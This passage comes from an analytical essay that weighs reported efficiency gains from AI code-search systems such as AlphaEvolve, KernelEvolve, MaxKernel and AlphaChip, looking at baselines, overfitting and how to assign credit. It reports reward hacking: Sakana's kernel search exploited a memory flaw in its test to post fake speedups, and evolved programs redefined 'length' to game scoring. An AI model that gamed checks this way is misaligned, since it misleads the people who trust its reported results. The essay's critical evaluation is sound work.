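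Chen and colleagues conclude that the starting point helped Gemini 3 Pro get past a barrier it couldn't cross from scratch. This is plausible, but they describe only one search of each kind, and the successful one also benefited from the 60 rounds that produced its starting point. A longer search from scratch might have succeeded too. The 0.61% speedup is for clang alone, the program used to score the candidates, so it isn't clear that other programs would speed up at all.

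In the earlier slides, a search on the same task finished 0.2% behind LLVM, a result the team called "on par with manual heuristics". The later paper gives 2.4% for the search with Gemini 2.5 Pro and doesn't explain the difference. The team may have changed the test in between, for example by strengthening the baseline.

The two searches from scratch still allow a comparison between generations of language models, because they had the same task and starting rule. The newer model got closer to LLVM, which fits the claim that AlphaEvolve improves as its language model does, although the newer model also had 40 more rounds.

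#### Rules closer to AI training

In another of the team's tasks, AlphaEvolve worked on the LLVM rule that decides the order in which a program's values compete for registers, the few storage slots inside a processor. Its new rule gave every value the same priority. Google's search software ran 0.15% slower with this rule than with LLVM's elaborate one, which suggests that the elaborate rule improved performance very little on this workload.

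Two tasks involved XLA, Google's compiler for AI models. In one, the compiler must choose, from many equivalent versions of a calculation, the one that needs the least computation. The evolved rule chose versions estimated to need 7% less computation than those chosen by hand-written rules. The estimates came from a formula, without running the calculations, so they are weaker evidence than a timed benchmark.

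The other task was to divide a model among TPUs so that they exchange little data and don't run out of memory. Google had held a public contest on this problem, with five public cases and 20 private ones. The team evolved a program on the public cases and tested it on the private ones. It did about as well as the top entries and ranks fourth out of 20 teams in the slides. According to the slides, the team hadn't yet tested either XLA rule in the full compiler. There is less evidence for these rules than for any other part of Magellan, though they are the parts most likely to make AI training cheaper.

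### MaxKernel: writing entire kernels for TPUs

AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini changed how an existing kernel divided up its matrices. Google has since released MaxKernel, a system in which several language-model agents write and improve whole kernels for TPUs. They time each version, use a profiler to find the slowest steps, and try again. *MaxKernel* (2026) reports that on the JAXBench benchmark, the resulting kernels were on average 1.62 times as fast as XLA alone. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large speedups.

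A higher figure appeared in November 2026. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*, a news article (Voss, 2026), says a revised version of the paper reports that MaxKernel's code ran 2.32 times as fast as human-written code on eight "production kernels". The article gives a speedup of 1.58 times for the full benchmark, slightly less than the earlier 1.62.

The eight kernels probably come from public code rather than the code Google uses to train Gemini. *JAXBench* (Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 50 tasks, 17 of which it calls production operations. These 17 come from MaxText, a public library with versions of models such as Llama and DeepSeek. Eight of them have hand-optimized kernels from another public library, Tokamax. If these are the eight in the article, the human baseline is expert work, but the 2.32 figure doesn't measure how much time MaxKernel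 would save in Google's own training.

A post on Google's developer forum, also titled *MaxKernel*, describes one specific change the system made. It modified a kernel to handle inputs with padding at the start, adding safeguards against deadlocks and against reading outside the permitted memory. The change is in a pull request, a proposal to merge code into a shared project. Its effect on speed was negligible because the aim was to make the kernel work correctly. A fix like this can easily matter more to a user than a speedup of a few percent, but it will rarely appear in a list of gains because there is no percentage to report.

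Many groups now build agents that write kernels. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a paper on one such system, cites at least seven others from 2025 and 2026. Meta says its system already supplies kernels for the company's products.

### Meta: kernels for ad models

*KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by a team at Meta, describes a system that writes kernels mainly for the models that choose which ads people see. Meta has more than 1,500 such models. They run on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on Meta's own chip, MTIA, and a kernel written for one type of chip often has to be rewritten for another. The team estimates that writing each version takes an expert two to eight weeks and says KernelEvolve reduces this to hours.

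KernelEvolve's search works much like AlphaEvolve's. It scores each kernel by its speedup over code from the compiler in PyTorch, the software Meta's models are written in, and a kernel that gives wrong results scores zero. The language model can be one of Meta's own models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5, or OpenAI's GPT-5. A gain inside one AI developer can therefore come from a competitor's model, which makes it harder to treat such gains as a company's AI improving itself.

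The team reports speedups from 1.25 to 17 times. These are much larger than the 23% for Gemini's kernel, and much of the difference comes from the baselines. The paper's most detailed example is a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small filter along a sequence, in this case a record of a user's past actions. The baseline is PyTorch's ordinary version, which runs five kernels in a row, three of which only rearrange data in memory. KernelEvolve's version uses two kernels and runs 2.30 times as fast on Nvidia's H100 with inputs of the size Meta uses.

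However, engineers already commonly sped up this operation by treating the sequence as a two-dimensional image one pixel high, which let them use a routine that Nvidia has heavily optimized. KernelEvolve's version is only 1.62 times as fast as this method. The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters on other chips.

| Chip | Speedup over the ordinary version | Speedup over the two-dimensional method |
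|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

On the MI350, almost the entire gain disappears when the baseline is the method a knowledgeable engineer would use. A large gain remains on MTIA, probably because people have had much less time to write good software for Meta's own chip. The paper's largest speedup, 17×, is also on MTIA. Heavily optimized basic operations often had little or no room for improvement. For example, KernelEvolve's kernel for simple addition reached only 0.70 times the speed of PyTorch's.

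The convolution kernel is also specialized. On a much larger input that the search hadn't targeted, it took about twice as long as the two-dimensional method. Meta therefore tests the kernels in advance and uses the standard library wherever the library is faster. This prevents a slowdown in its products, but it limits the speedup to the inputs for which Meta uses the new kernel.

As with Gemini's kernel, the saving for the whole model is smaller. The team says convolutions dominate the computation in this type of model. A 1.62× speedup would cut the total running time by 23% if convolutions took up 60% of it, and by about 4% if they took up 10%.

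Some of KernelEvolve's benefit comes from supplying kernels that didn't exist before. Meta's ad models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if even one has no kernel for MTIA, the whole model can't run there. Meta may then have to prepare the data on separate machines with ordinary processors. In one production model, the extra network traffic added 10–20 milliseconds to a response that should take less than 100. A kernel for the missing operation would avoid this delay even if it were slow. The usual speedup figure can't measure this gain because there is no earlier kernel to compare with.

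The team writes that KernelEvolve runs continuously in Meta's production systems and generates kernels for hundreds of models that serve billions of people. That is a stronger claim of practical use than Chen and colleagues make for Magellan's rules. Still, the speedups of 1.25 to 17 times come from benchmarks of individual kernels.

Ad models are also only loosely related to frontier AI research. KernelEvolve did make attention 4.6 times as fast for a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the team labels the operation "vanilla" attention, which suggests that the baseline didn't use FlashAttention, so the gain over current practice would probably be much smaller.

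### The main cases side by side

The table covers the main cases published since AlphaEvolve's first four results. "Claim only" means the developer gave no method or measurement that an outsider could assess.

| Artifact | Baseline | Gain | Strength of evidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: cache replacement policies | Not stated | Two days of work instead of months | Claim only | Novikov and colleagues |
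| Google: compaction rule for Spanner | Not described | 20% less write amplification | Claim only | Novikov and colleagues |
| Google: inlining rule for size | LLVM's hand-written rule | 5.23% smaller search application | Benchmark on the program used in the search | Chen and colleagues |
| Google: inlining rule for size | Neural network already in use | 8.79% smaller programs, against 8.52% for the network | Benchmark on more than ten production programs | Chen and colleagues |
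| Google: inlining rule for speed | LLVM's hand-written rule | 0.61% faster clang | Benchmark on the program used in the search | Chen and colleagues |
| Google: rule for choosing among equivalent calculations in XLA | Hand-written rules | 7% lower estimated cost | Cost formula, no timing | Chen and colleagues |
| Google: TPU kernels by MaxKernel | XLA's own optimizations | 1.62× average speedup | Benchmark | *MaxKernel* |
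| Meta: convolution kernel on the H100 | Two-dimensional method | 1.62× speedup | Benchmark at production size | *KernelEvolve* |
| Meta: normalization kernel on MTIA | PyTorch | 17× speedup | Benchmark | *KernelEvolve* |

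## How can a reported gain turn out smaller than claimed?

Developers themselves measured nearly all the gains described so far, and outsiders can rarely repeat the measurements. When outsiders have looked closely at such claims, some gains have shrunk or disappeared. This can happen even when developers are honest, because an accurate measurement can still mislead if the baseline is weak or the evaluator rewards the wrong thing.

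### AlphaChip and the choice of baseline

AlphaChip is a Google system that arranges the parts of a chip. A block, or section of a chip, can contain hundreds of large components called macros and millions of tiny logic cells. Engineers try to place the macros so that the wires stay short, because long wires tend to slow a chip and increase its power use. AlphaChip's neural network places the macros one at a time and learns by trial and error from a score for each finished layout.

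AlphaChip's developers reported in a 2021 Nature article that it took less than six hours to produce chip layouts as good as those of human experts or better. An earlier version of the article, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), describes training AlphaChip's network on 20 TPU blocks and then applying it to five new ones. It compares the results with layouts that a chip design team had refined over several weeks, and with those of two automated methods. One was RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). The other was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

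Google later used AlphaChip layouts in the chips that train its AI models. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports 10 of these layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium.

Critics argued that AlphaChip was compared with weak baselines. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Markov complains that the Nature article doesn't describe the human designers' qualifications or effort. He also writes that Google ran RePlAce on simplified circuits it wasn't designed for, and that annealing should have had as much computing power as AlphaChip. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UCSD (2023) ran Google's public code on open chip designs and found that annealing and commercial software did better.

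People on both sides had a stake in the outcome. Goldie and her coauthors were defending their own system. They point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written one of the studies he reviewed. Kahng helped develop RePlAce.

#### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues say that the UCSD team tested a weakened version of AlphaChip. The team skipped pre-training, in which the network learns from practice on other blocks. It also collected training experience with 26 parallel processes instead of 512, used 8 GPUs instead of 16, and stopped training too early. Its test designs used older 45 and 12 nanometer chip technologies, while Google's TPU blocks were below 7 nanometers. Skipping pre-training was probably the most serious omission. In Google's test, a network without it needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6.

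The same reply describes a 2020 comparison in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. This is good evidence for AlphaChip, but the comparison didn't include annealing, and software licenses prevent Google from publishing it in full.

Nature also investigated the article. It published an addendum by the developers in September 2024 and removed a note warning readers that the performance claims were in question. Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns.

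#### The second re-test

The UCSD team then repeated its study in a way that met most of Google's objections. A journal accepted the new version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. The team started from the pre-trained network that Google had released, collected experience with 256 processes, trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest, and added designs in 7-nanometer technology. It still used 8 GPUs because Google researchers had recommended a setup of that size.

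One of the new tests used the only TPU-era design that Google has made public, a processor called Ariane. AlphaChip scored 0.761, where lower is better. Google's published run scored 0.787, which suggests that the UCSD team set the system up correctly. Annealing scored 0.750, and its layout needed an estimated 14% less wire than AlphaChip's.

The team also tested three designs in each of three chip technologies. Annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of these nine cases, although AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in most of them. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine and used far less computing time. On one large design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and Cadence's program fewer than 3.

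The shortfall that critics report can also be smaller in newer tests. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, computer scientist Patrick Madden estimates that Google's method needs 35% more wire than RePlAce, based on the first UCSD results and a different set of chips. In the nine newer cases, the pre-trained AlphaChip needed about 11% more wire than RePlAce on average, and slightly less than RePlAce in three of them.

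The updated study seriously weakens the claim that AlphaChip beats other methods in general. It is weaker evidence about TPUs, because Google hasn't released the TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would never put inferior layouts into a multibillion-dollar chip project to support a research paper, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip. That is a good reason to think the layouts were at least as good as what Google's engineers would have drawn, but it doesn't show that they were better than what annealing or today's commercial software would have produced. Similarly, on a smaller scale, nearly all of the gain from Magellan's inlining rule disappeared when the rule was compared with the neural network Google already had.

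### Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

The score that AlphaChip learns from is an approximation. It combines estimates of wire length, crowding and congestion, because fully measuring every layout would take too long. Cheng and colleagues compared the score with final measurements for 30 layouts of one design. Its agreement was 0.40 with final wire length and below 0.1 with two measures of timing, on a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

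The team included only layouts that already scored well, which usually makes a correlation look weaker. But a search must choose between such layouts in its final stages. Responding to an earlier version of this test, Goldie and colleagues say such weak correlations are common in machine learning, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal when they predict the next word. This is a fair defense of training on an approximate score, as long as the developer reports the gain in final measurements.

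A search can also find a mistake in the evaluator. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Programmers who tried the published kernels soon found that some of these speedups weren't real. One kernel reported to be about 150 times as fast was actually about three times slower.

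The evaluator was supposed to reject kernels that gave wrong answers, but the search had found a flaw in how the test code handled memory, which let some kernels pass without doing the whole calculation. Sakana AI confirmed this within days, apologized, and said the system had found other loopholes. The company tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its results.

The system cheated without being told to, because an evolutionary search keeps whatever scores highest and a kernel that skips the work is very fast. The size of the claimed speedup was also a warning sign. If a standard routine already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, no correct kernel that does the same arithmetic can be more than twice as fast. A 100-fold speedup is possible only if the baseline uses at most 1% of the chip's capacity, which is unusual for a common operation that experts have tuned.

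Even a bug-free evaluator can overstate a gain if the search fits the test cases too closely. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. They took programs evolved for problems from a programming competition and rescored them on private test cases that the search hadn't seen. Two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points, and another system's private rating rose by 1,606 points on the same problem. There were only 30 such comparisons across the four systems, so the exact rate of overfitting is uncertain, but it clearly does happen.

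### The 4×4 matrix method and earlier work

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues present it as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method, which takes 49. They acknowledge in a footnote that methods using fewer than 49 already existed, but say these can't be applied recursively to larger matrices.

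One of those methods is older than Strassen's. Shmuel Winograd published it in 1968, and it relies on this identity:

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂

The left side takes two multiplications and the right side takes three, but two of those three can be reused. The product *x*₁*x*₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, and *y*₁*y*₂ only on a column of the second, so each needs calculating only once. The product of two 4×4 matrices has 16 entries, each the sum of two such pairs. Each pair needs one new multiplication, which makes 32, and the reused products add 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, for a total of 48.

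However, the identity works only if *y*₂*x*₂ equals *x*₂*y*₂. This is true of numbers but generally not of matrices, which matters when multiplying large matrices. Strassen's method splits each large matrix into a grid of smaller ones and is then applied again to multiply those. AlphaEvolve's method can be used the same way, but Winograd's can't. AlphaEvolve's result is therefore new, but "fewer than 49 multiplications" doesn't accurately describe what is new about it.

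The practical gain is small. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves about 2% at each level of recursion. Over five levels, on matrices with 1,024 rows, the total saving is about 10%. Real programs rarely use that many levels, because the extra additions and data movement take more time than the avoided multiplications would.

Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, raises another objection in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes three ordinary multiplications. Davis calculates that for matrices of ordinary numbers, the method could need 50 to 144 multiplications, so it might be worse than Strassen's. In June 2025, outside mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic answered this objection by converting AlphaEvolve's method into one that also takes 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers.

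The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a kernel that still multiplied matrices in the usual way, not from the 48-multiplication method. The two results are easy to confuse because both concern matrix multiplication and Google announced them on the same day. A reader who does so could wrongly conclude that a mathematical breakthrough is already speeding up AI training.

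### Missing failures

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Davis complains that they published the statements of only the 13 problems where it did better. Their online notes say they left out problems where it only matched the record "to avoid clutter", which Davis calls a lame justification.

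Davis gives the example of the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Davis wants to know whether the team also tried other dimensions and failed, because one success in one attempt would be much more impressive than one success in 20.

He also asks how many hours people spent on each problem, how many settings they tried and how much computing they used, for both failures and successes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the later paper on AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, partly addresses this by describing problems where the system fell short of known results.

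Google has described four early cases and a handful of later ones from its own computing systems, but nobody outside the company knows whether it tried ten projects or several hundred. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how likely the next project is to succeed, or subtract the cost of the failures from the value of the gains, though this doesn't make the 0.7% or the 1% any smaller.

Unreported attempts can also inflate a measured gain when the measurements are noisy. Suppose a search produces 100 kernels that are all exactly as fast as the baseline, and each timing has a typical random error of 0.5%. On average, the kernel with the best timing will appear to be about 1.25% faster than the baseline. An error of that size hardly matters for a 23% speedup, but it could account for all of a gain as small as the 0.61% that Magellan reported for clang. Engineers can remove this error by timing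 the selected kernel again in a fresh test.

### Would a simpler search do as well?

Even when a gain is real, the search may have worked in a less impressive way than its developer suggests. Pelleriti and colleagues examined this by recording 121 runs of the four systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and a language model sorted every edit into types such as bug fixes, changes to the program's structure and tuning of its numbers.

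Most often, the edits tuned numbers, although structural changes and edits that made the code more efficient were more likely to raise the score. The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines a program gained were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

The team then tested how much of the progress came from tuning. It took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and adjusted their numbers with Bayesian optimization, a standard technique that uses earlier results to decide which values to try next. With only 24 evaluations per program, this matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. On one geometry task, the evolutionary search scored 0.521 after 100 rounds, while a program from the middle of the run scored 0.886 after tuning.

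The tuning started from programs that language models had written, so this result doesn't show that the models were unnecessary. It suggests that they contributed most early in a run, when they found a good structure, and that a cheaper method could have done much of the later work. Magellan's team divided the work in much the same way. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite a study by Gideoni and colleagues, which found that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems.

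It isn't clear how far these findings apply to AlphaEvolve. The four systems are separate from Google's, the tuning test covered only mathematics, and AlphaEvolve can evaluate thousands of programs in one search. Google's tiling rule chooses numbers, so a conventional tuning program might have found much of the gain. But it is hard to see how tuning alone could have produced the scheduling rule, which is a formula with no adjustable numbers.

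### Checks that would settle a claim

A strong baseline is the best existing method, including any that experts already use, given as much computing power and tuning as the AI system had. The developer should run the held-out test only once, on the finished artifact, and publish any measurement taken after deployment with its margin of error. A count of all attempts should include abandoned projects and the staff hours and computing power used on them.

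The table applies these checks to the three best-known cases inside Google.

| Check | Scheduling rule | Gemini tiling rule | AlphaChip's TPU layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong baseline | Yes, the rule in use | Yes, an expert's rule | Disputed |
| Held-out test | Yes | Yes, but the 23% may include shapes from the search | Yes, on blocks left out of pre-training |
| Measurement after deployment | Yes, but without a margin of error | Unclear | In use, but no measured effect on the finished chips |
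| Count of all attempts | No | No | No |

Google could most easily fill in the last row, because it could publish a count of projects and computing hours without revealing anything about its code or chip designs.

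## How much of a gain would have happened without the AI?

A gain can be accurately measured even if the company would have got most of it without the AI system. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so any estimate depends on what the engineers would probably have done and which other tools they had.

### Three things that could have happened instead

The AI adds the most when nobody would have looked for the improvement. AlphaEvolve's faster attention code is a plausible example, because it came from editing compiler output, which Novikov and colleagues say engineers typically don't modify directly. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes engineers at Klarna, a Google customer, as saying that the system found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". That claim, made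 after the fact, is hard to check. A director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, makes a more believable claim in the same post, that his engineers can now routinely test some optimizations that used to take too long to explore.

In other cases, engineers would have found the improvement later. This is probably true of the tiling rule for Gemini's kernel. Google already had an expert-written rule, the kernel was important to its main AI model, and a new generation of TPUs would have given someone a reason to revisit the rule.

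Finally, another tool might have found the improvement immediately, as Google's synthesis tools did with the unnecessary bits in the TPU circuit. In that case, the AI adds almost nothing, however much the result improves on the baseline.

Whether to assume Google could have used other AI tools depends on whether the question is about AlphaEvolve or AI as a whole. Suppose an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve would have found the tiling rule a day later. AlphaEvolve itself would then have added very little, because Google could have used the copy. But the copy also relies on a language model, so estimating how much AI as a whole contributes to AI progress requires a comparison with what Google would have achieved with neither system, using only its engineers and conventional software.

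### The value of getting a gain early

A simple formula covers all three cases:

value = *g* × *C* × *T* − search cost

Here *g* is the fractional gain, *C* is the monthly computing the gain applies to, and *T* is how many months sooner the AI produced the gain. If another tool would have found the improvement at once, *T* is close to zero. If nobody would have looked for it, *T* is the whole time the artifact stays in use. That time is limited because a tiling rule, for example, may be worthless once the company retires the chip it was made for.

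To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose a company spends $100 million a month on training and an AI system finds a change that saves 1% of that. The search evaluated 1,000 programs, each using 100 chip-hours at $3 per chip-hour, for a total of $300,000. Staff time cost another $200,000.

| *T* | Computing saved, as a share of one month's total | Savings | Value after the search cost |
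|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| 6 months | 6% | $6 million | $5.5 million |
| 24 months | 24% | $24 million | $23.5 million |

The value at 24 months is 47 times the value at one month. The other terms are much less uncertain. The company knows its computing budget and can add up what the search cost. A reported 1% gain could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, but with *T* fixed at six months, that only moves the value between $2.5 million and $8.5 million.

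In this example, the search pays for itself if it brings the gain forward by half a month. Failed searches raise that threshold. If only one search in ten succeeds and they all cost the same, the successful one must bring the gain forward by at least five months to cover the $5 million cost of all ten.

The formula assumes that the engineers' later solution would have been just as good as the AI's. If theirs would have saved only 0.6%, the AI's solution would still save an extra 0.4% after they found it. The formula also holds *C* constant. If the company's computing doubled every year, a 24-month lead would be worth about 52% of the first month's computing instead of 24%. Finally, the formula leaves out the value of the engineers' time, which they can spend on something else.

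#### Why T is hard to estimate

Google hasn't published an estimate of *T* for any of these gains. The closest figures it has published are estimates of the expert effort that AlphaEvolve replaced, such as the months of work on cache policies that Novikov and colleagues mention. But the delay *T* also depends on when an expert would have started. If a kernel takes an expert three months to optimize and she can't start for nine months, *T* is about a year, but it is only about one month if a colleague was already two months into the same work when the search started.

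A company could use its own records to estimate roughly how much of a gain would have happened without the AI. If engineers had been finding a similar improvement in a kernel about once a year, the AI probably brought the next one forward by less than a year. Giving the same task to engineers who aren't allowed to use the AI would be more reliable, but few companies would want to pay for a solution they already have.

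Even a complete public record may not show how much of a gain would have happened without the AI. One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems asks for sets of whole numbers that have many more differences than sums, with progress measured by a number called θ. A construction from 2007 gave 1.14465, and AlphaEvolve raised this to 1.1584. Eight days after Google's announcement, *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)* (Gerbicz, 2025) reached 1.173050. Gerbicz had noticed that the 2007 construction allowed larger numbers than it usually needed, so he capped them. With the cap, he could beat AlphaEvolve's result by trying 896 combinations of settings, which took less than a second on one processor core. *Sums and differences of sets* (Zheng, 2025) later raised the figure to 1.173077.

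AlphaEvolve may have brought the improvement forward by much more than eight days. The 2007 record had stood for 18 years, and the title and timing of Gerbicz's paper suggest that AlphaEvolve's result drew him to the problem. Without that result, this easy improvement might have waited many more years, so *T* could be anything from days to decades. The case fits the general finding in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had put in the time to find. An important kernel gets much more attention from engineers than this problem got from mathematicians, so *T* is probably shorter for the tiling rule.

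### What people contribute to a search

People choose the problem and set up the search, so no search would have happened without them. Engineers also "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision", according to the JetBrains director.

The amount of work that goes into problem statements varies widely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* draws on work with two groups of experts. The group inside Google spent many months on problem statements and also helped develop AlphaEvolve's interface. When they wanted an arrangement of as many touching spheres as possible, for instance, they learned that AlphaEvolve did better if they asked for a program that searched for one within a time limit than if they asked for the arrangement directly.

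The researchers built lessons like this into an assistant that drafts the problem statement, starting program and evaluator from a short description. Eleven mathematicians from outside Google used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. One said they would never have got anywhere if they had to write the code themselves.

The mathematicians still had plenty to do. Programs often got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, including one that defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. One participant said it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Another had a problem where only complete solutions scored well, so the scores didn't show whether the search was getting closer. That participant and the AlphaEvolve team had to work out how to give partial credit.

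The study is useful evidence about the kind of work people do, but not about how much credit they deserve for the result. It covers only mathematics, its participants had no strict limits on computing, and it doesn't compare their results with what they would have achieved without AlphaEvolve.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives a much lower estimate of the effort, at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. The two accounts are compatible because the mathematicians who gave the lower estimate say they got better at prompting the system with practice. The months were spent learning to use the system, after which each new problem took hours.

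The same paper also reports that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve tried to make a certain kind of point set as small as possible and at first managed only modest reductions. The team then told it that a much smaller set was possible, without explaining how to build one, and it soon found sets of about that size. People can give a hint like this only if they already know what is achievable, and for a new kernel they often don't.

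*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the effect of human setup with the effect of the search on the uncertainty inequality, a problem where the goal is to lower a bound. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three search methods tested in the paper, two of them very simple, also reached 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the search covered more kinds of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, each for $20 or less. The reformulation therefore improved the result roughly 20 times as much as the original search had, although someone still had to run a search to get the benefit.

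The team also ran an open-source system, ShinkaEvolve, on a problem about packing circles into a square. It matched an earlier published result in all three runs with expert hints in its instructions and in one of three runs without them. Six runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the direction agrees with what the mathematicians found.

Choosing a starting program also takes judgment, and a better one doesn't always help. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to improve the performance of computer systems, a search that began with an overly simple program for reordering a table got stuck. But on a scheduling task, a simple starting program led to a better final result than a more sophisticated one, which kept the search from exploring other approaches.

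### Splitting the credit

Suppose people and an AI system together produce a kernel change that saves 1%. The AI writes the new code, and people build the evaluator that the search requires, so the whole gain would be lost without either one. If each gets credit for everything that would be lost without it, each gets 100%, and the total is 200%.

The Shapley value divides credit among the parties so that their shares add up to 100%. Each party's share is the amount the gain increases when that party joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. If a 1% gain requires both people and the AI, whichever joins first adds nothing and whichever joins second adds 1%. Each therefore averages 0.5%, or half the credit.

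The split changes if engineers could have achieved part of the gain alone. Suppose they would have saved 0.4% by hand, and the AI would still have saved nothing without them.

| Order of joining | People add | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| People, then AI | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| AI, then people | 1.0% | 0% |
| Average | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The AI's Shapley value gives it 30% of the credit, but the company would lose 60% of the gain without it. The Shapley value is lower because people also get credit for making the search possible. The company should use the 60% figure when deciding whether to use the AI.

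The AI's share of the credit also depends on how one counts the parties. When a gain requires the AI, the engineer who wrote the evaluator, and the expert who chose the problem, the AI gets half the credit if the two people count as one party and a third if they count separately.

The Shapley value can't show what would have happened without the AI either. It is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a party that adds nothing gets nothing, parties that add the same amount get equal shares, and the shares for two separate results can be added together. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that under these conditions, credit can't depend on other ways of reaching the same result.

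Suppose a conventional tuning program would have found the same kernel change. If the calculation covers only the search that took place, the AI still gets half the credit. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that one can instead count alternatives in what each group could achieve. People alone could then have saved the full 1% with the tuning program, so the AI gets nothing. The AI's share therefore depends on a judgment, made before the calculation, about what would have happened without it.

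It can even be unclear which contributions came from people. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that an AI system can influence a project's goals and constraints through its suggestions, and that this influence is hard to detect in the finished product. For example, when AlphaEvolve's setup assistant drafts an evaluator and a mathematician corrects the draft, the evaluator is partly the AI's work.

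### Is "AI-discovered" an overstatement?

Some practitioners think the AI gets too much attention. *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, an article on the software news site InfoQ, quotes one who had studied publications on several such systems and attributes the results in almost all cases to "very well designed environments" for the language model and the search. The article adds that building the evaluator takes real work. Gideoni and colleagues' experiment with the uncertainty inequality supports this view, since a person's reformulation of the problem mattered far more than the choice of search method.

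Others would reply that setup is reusable and getting easier. If engineers take three months to build an evaluator for kernels and use it for ten searches, the setup time is about nine days per search. AI systems can also do more of the setup themselves. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends starting a search from three to five different programs, which a coding assistant could write. Google now offers an add-on that lets coding agents such as Claude Code help run AlphaEvolve.

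Easier setup matters for the value formula because it lowers the search cost, so companies can look for improvements that nobody would have bothered with before. But it doesn't automatically give the AI a larger share of the credit. As long as the search can't start without people, their Shapley value in the simplest example stays at a half, whether they spend three months on the setup or an hour.

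The AI's share would grow if it could achieve part of the gain alone. For example, if it could choose a problem, write a sound evaluator and save 0.5% by itself, its share would rise to 75%, assuming that people alone still save nothing and that people and AI together still save 1%. Google hasn't described a case like this in its own infrastructure. AlphaEvolve discovered the scheduling rule in the sense that no engineer had specified the formula, but it used a simulator that Google's engineers had built and worked on a problem they had chosen.

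## How much do the known gains add to the pace of AI progress?

Google's two best-documented gains are a 1% cut in Gemini's training time and the recovery of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Even if AlphaEvolve deserves all the credit for both, each is equivalent to only about two or three days of ordinary progress, because AI developers' methods and computing capacity have both been improving several-fold a year.

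### What one kernel can save

A formula called Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If the part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

saving = *p* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The figures for Gemini's kernel imply that it took about 5.3% of training time, or 4.3% if "23% faster" means 23% less time. No improvement to the kernel could save more than that.

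| Speed of the kernel | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23× | 1.0% |
| 2× | 2.7% |
| 10× | 4.8% |
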